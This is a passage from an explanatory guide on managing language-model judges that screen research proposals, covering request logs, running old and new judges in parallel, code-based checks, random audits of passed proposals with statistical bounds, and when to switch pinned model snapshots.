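Sunkavalli stored every request and response word for word, and used this log to identify and exclude one Sonnet 4 score that arrived 95 seconds after the provider had started refusing requests. A research team's log would be much smaller and cost almost nothing to keep.

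Pinning a snapshot makes this record more useful, because an alias in the log shows only what the team requested. If the response doesn't include the version used, the team can only infer it from the date.

### Running the old and new judges together

When the team wants to change judges, the old and new judges should both assess every new proposal for a few weeks, in separate sessions. Comparing them on the anchors alone isn't enough, because the anchors can understate the effect of the switch on current work, as they did when Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5.

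During the overlap, the safest rule is to stop a proposal if either judge flags it. A person then reads the proposals on which the judges disagree. If the new judge's extra flags are mostly fair, the team can switch with some confidence. If the new judge passes proposals in which the old one caught real flaws, the team can see what it would miss after switching. The rule raises the false-alarm rate, so it suits a short overlap better than permanent use.

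The team should never combine the two judges' scores in one average or ranking, because a difference in strictness, such as the one between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, would look like a difference in quality. Pass rates have the same problem, so a chart of monthly passes needs a break on the day of the switch. If the team needs one ranking, the same judge should score every proposal in it.

### Let code check what it can

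Some checks don't need a language model. A short program can test whether the same examples appear in the training and test data, whether two systems in a comparison had the same computing budget, or whether a reported percentage matches the counts. It gives the same results for the same input unless someone edits it.

Code can also find missing parts if proposals follow a fixed form. The form might ask for a metric for every advantage the proposal claims. Two models passed a speech-processing proposal in SoundnessBench although it had no measure of computation. On this form, that field would have been empty, and a program would reject the proposal every time.

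A program can't check whether the answer in a field makes sense. If a field is for the design's method of observing a chatbot's beliefs, someone could enter "counting hedges" and the program would accept it. The judge and the human reviewers still have to assess that answer.

### Auditing the passes

To find out what the judge misses, people have to examine a random sample of the proposals it passed. If they choose proposals that look suspicious instead, they may find more flaws, but they won't learn how common flaws are among all the passed proposals.

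Suppose reviewers examine 60 randomly chosen passes and find no bad ones. If a share p of all passes is bad, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

If the true share were higher than 4.9%, an audit of 60 items would have less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. For any audit that finds nothing, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of items. The table gives the upper bound for audits of different sizes.

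| Passes audited | None bad | One bad | Two bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 28.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

Finding no bad passes in an audit of 20 is weak reassurance, since as many as one pass in seven could still be bad. Lowering that limit to 1% takes an audit of about 300 passes with no bad ones, which is more than most teams could check.

The bound also assumes the reviewers recognise every bad proposal. If they catch only 90%, the bound for a clean audit of 60 rises to about 5.4%. Reviewers may also be less critical of work they know has passed. Mixing in some flagged proposals and a few with seeded flaws makes the judge's verdict harder to guess, and the team can use the seeded flaws to estimate how often reviewers miss a bad proposal.

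An audit measures the rate of bad passes much better than it detects a change in that rate. In the example with 66 flags, the judge passed 134 constructs both before and after the update, but the number of bad ones rose from 14 to 22. An audit of 60 passes would find about 6 bad ones before the update and 10 after it. That difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. But either audit would show that far more than 5% of the passes were bad.

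A team needs to repeat the audit when the judge changes, because the old result doesn't reliably predict which proposals the new judge will pass. If the experiments take months, reviewers should examine the sample of passed proposals before the work begins, since a later audit can't recover the time already spent.

### How long to keep a pinned judge

Pinning gives the team a steady judge, and the monitoring data suggest that a provider can keep its models stable. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found no suspected changes in 19 OpenAI services over a combined 6.9 years of observation, while the other 170 services averaged about one suspected change a year each. By the same reasoning as in the audit, the OpenAI services could still have changed as often as once every 2.3 years. Chauvin and colleagues also tested only one short prompt and counted only large shifts.

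But a pinned judge keeps missing the same flaws. Suppose a new version catches 65% of bad constructs and the pinned one catches 50%, with the same false-alarm rate. If 40 of 200 constructs are bad, keeping the pinned judge lets six more of them through. If each leads to a month of wasted work, that is probably worse than the trouble of switching. The team will also have to switch when the provider retires the snapshot, and may then have only 60 days to compare the judges.

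It makes sense to keep one pinned judge for the length of a project, or for a fixed period such as six months, and to test new releases as they appear. If a new one is clearly better, the team can run both judges together and switch after one project ends and before the next begins. A large improvement in catching flaws justifies switching sooner. After the switch, the new judge should reassess approved proposals whose experiments haven't started.

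Teams that run open-weight models themselves can keep a judge for as long as they like and control the software that serves it, but they still have to decide when a newer model is worth switching to.
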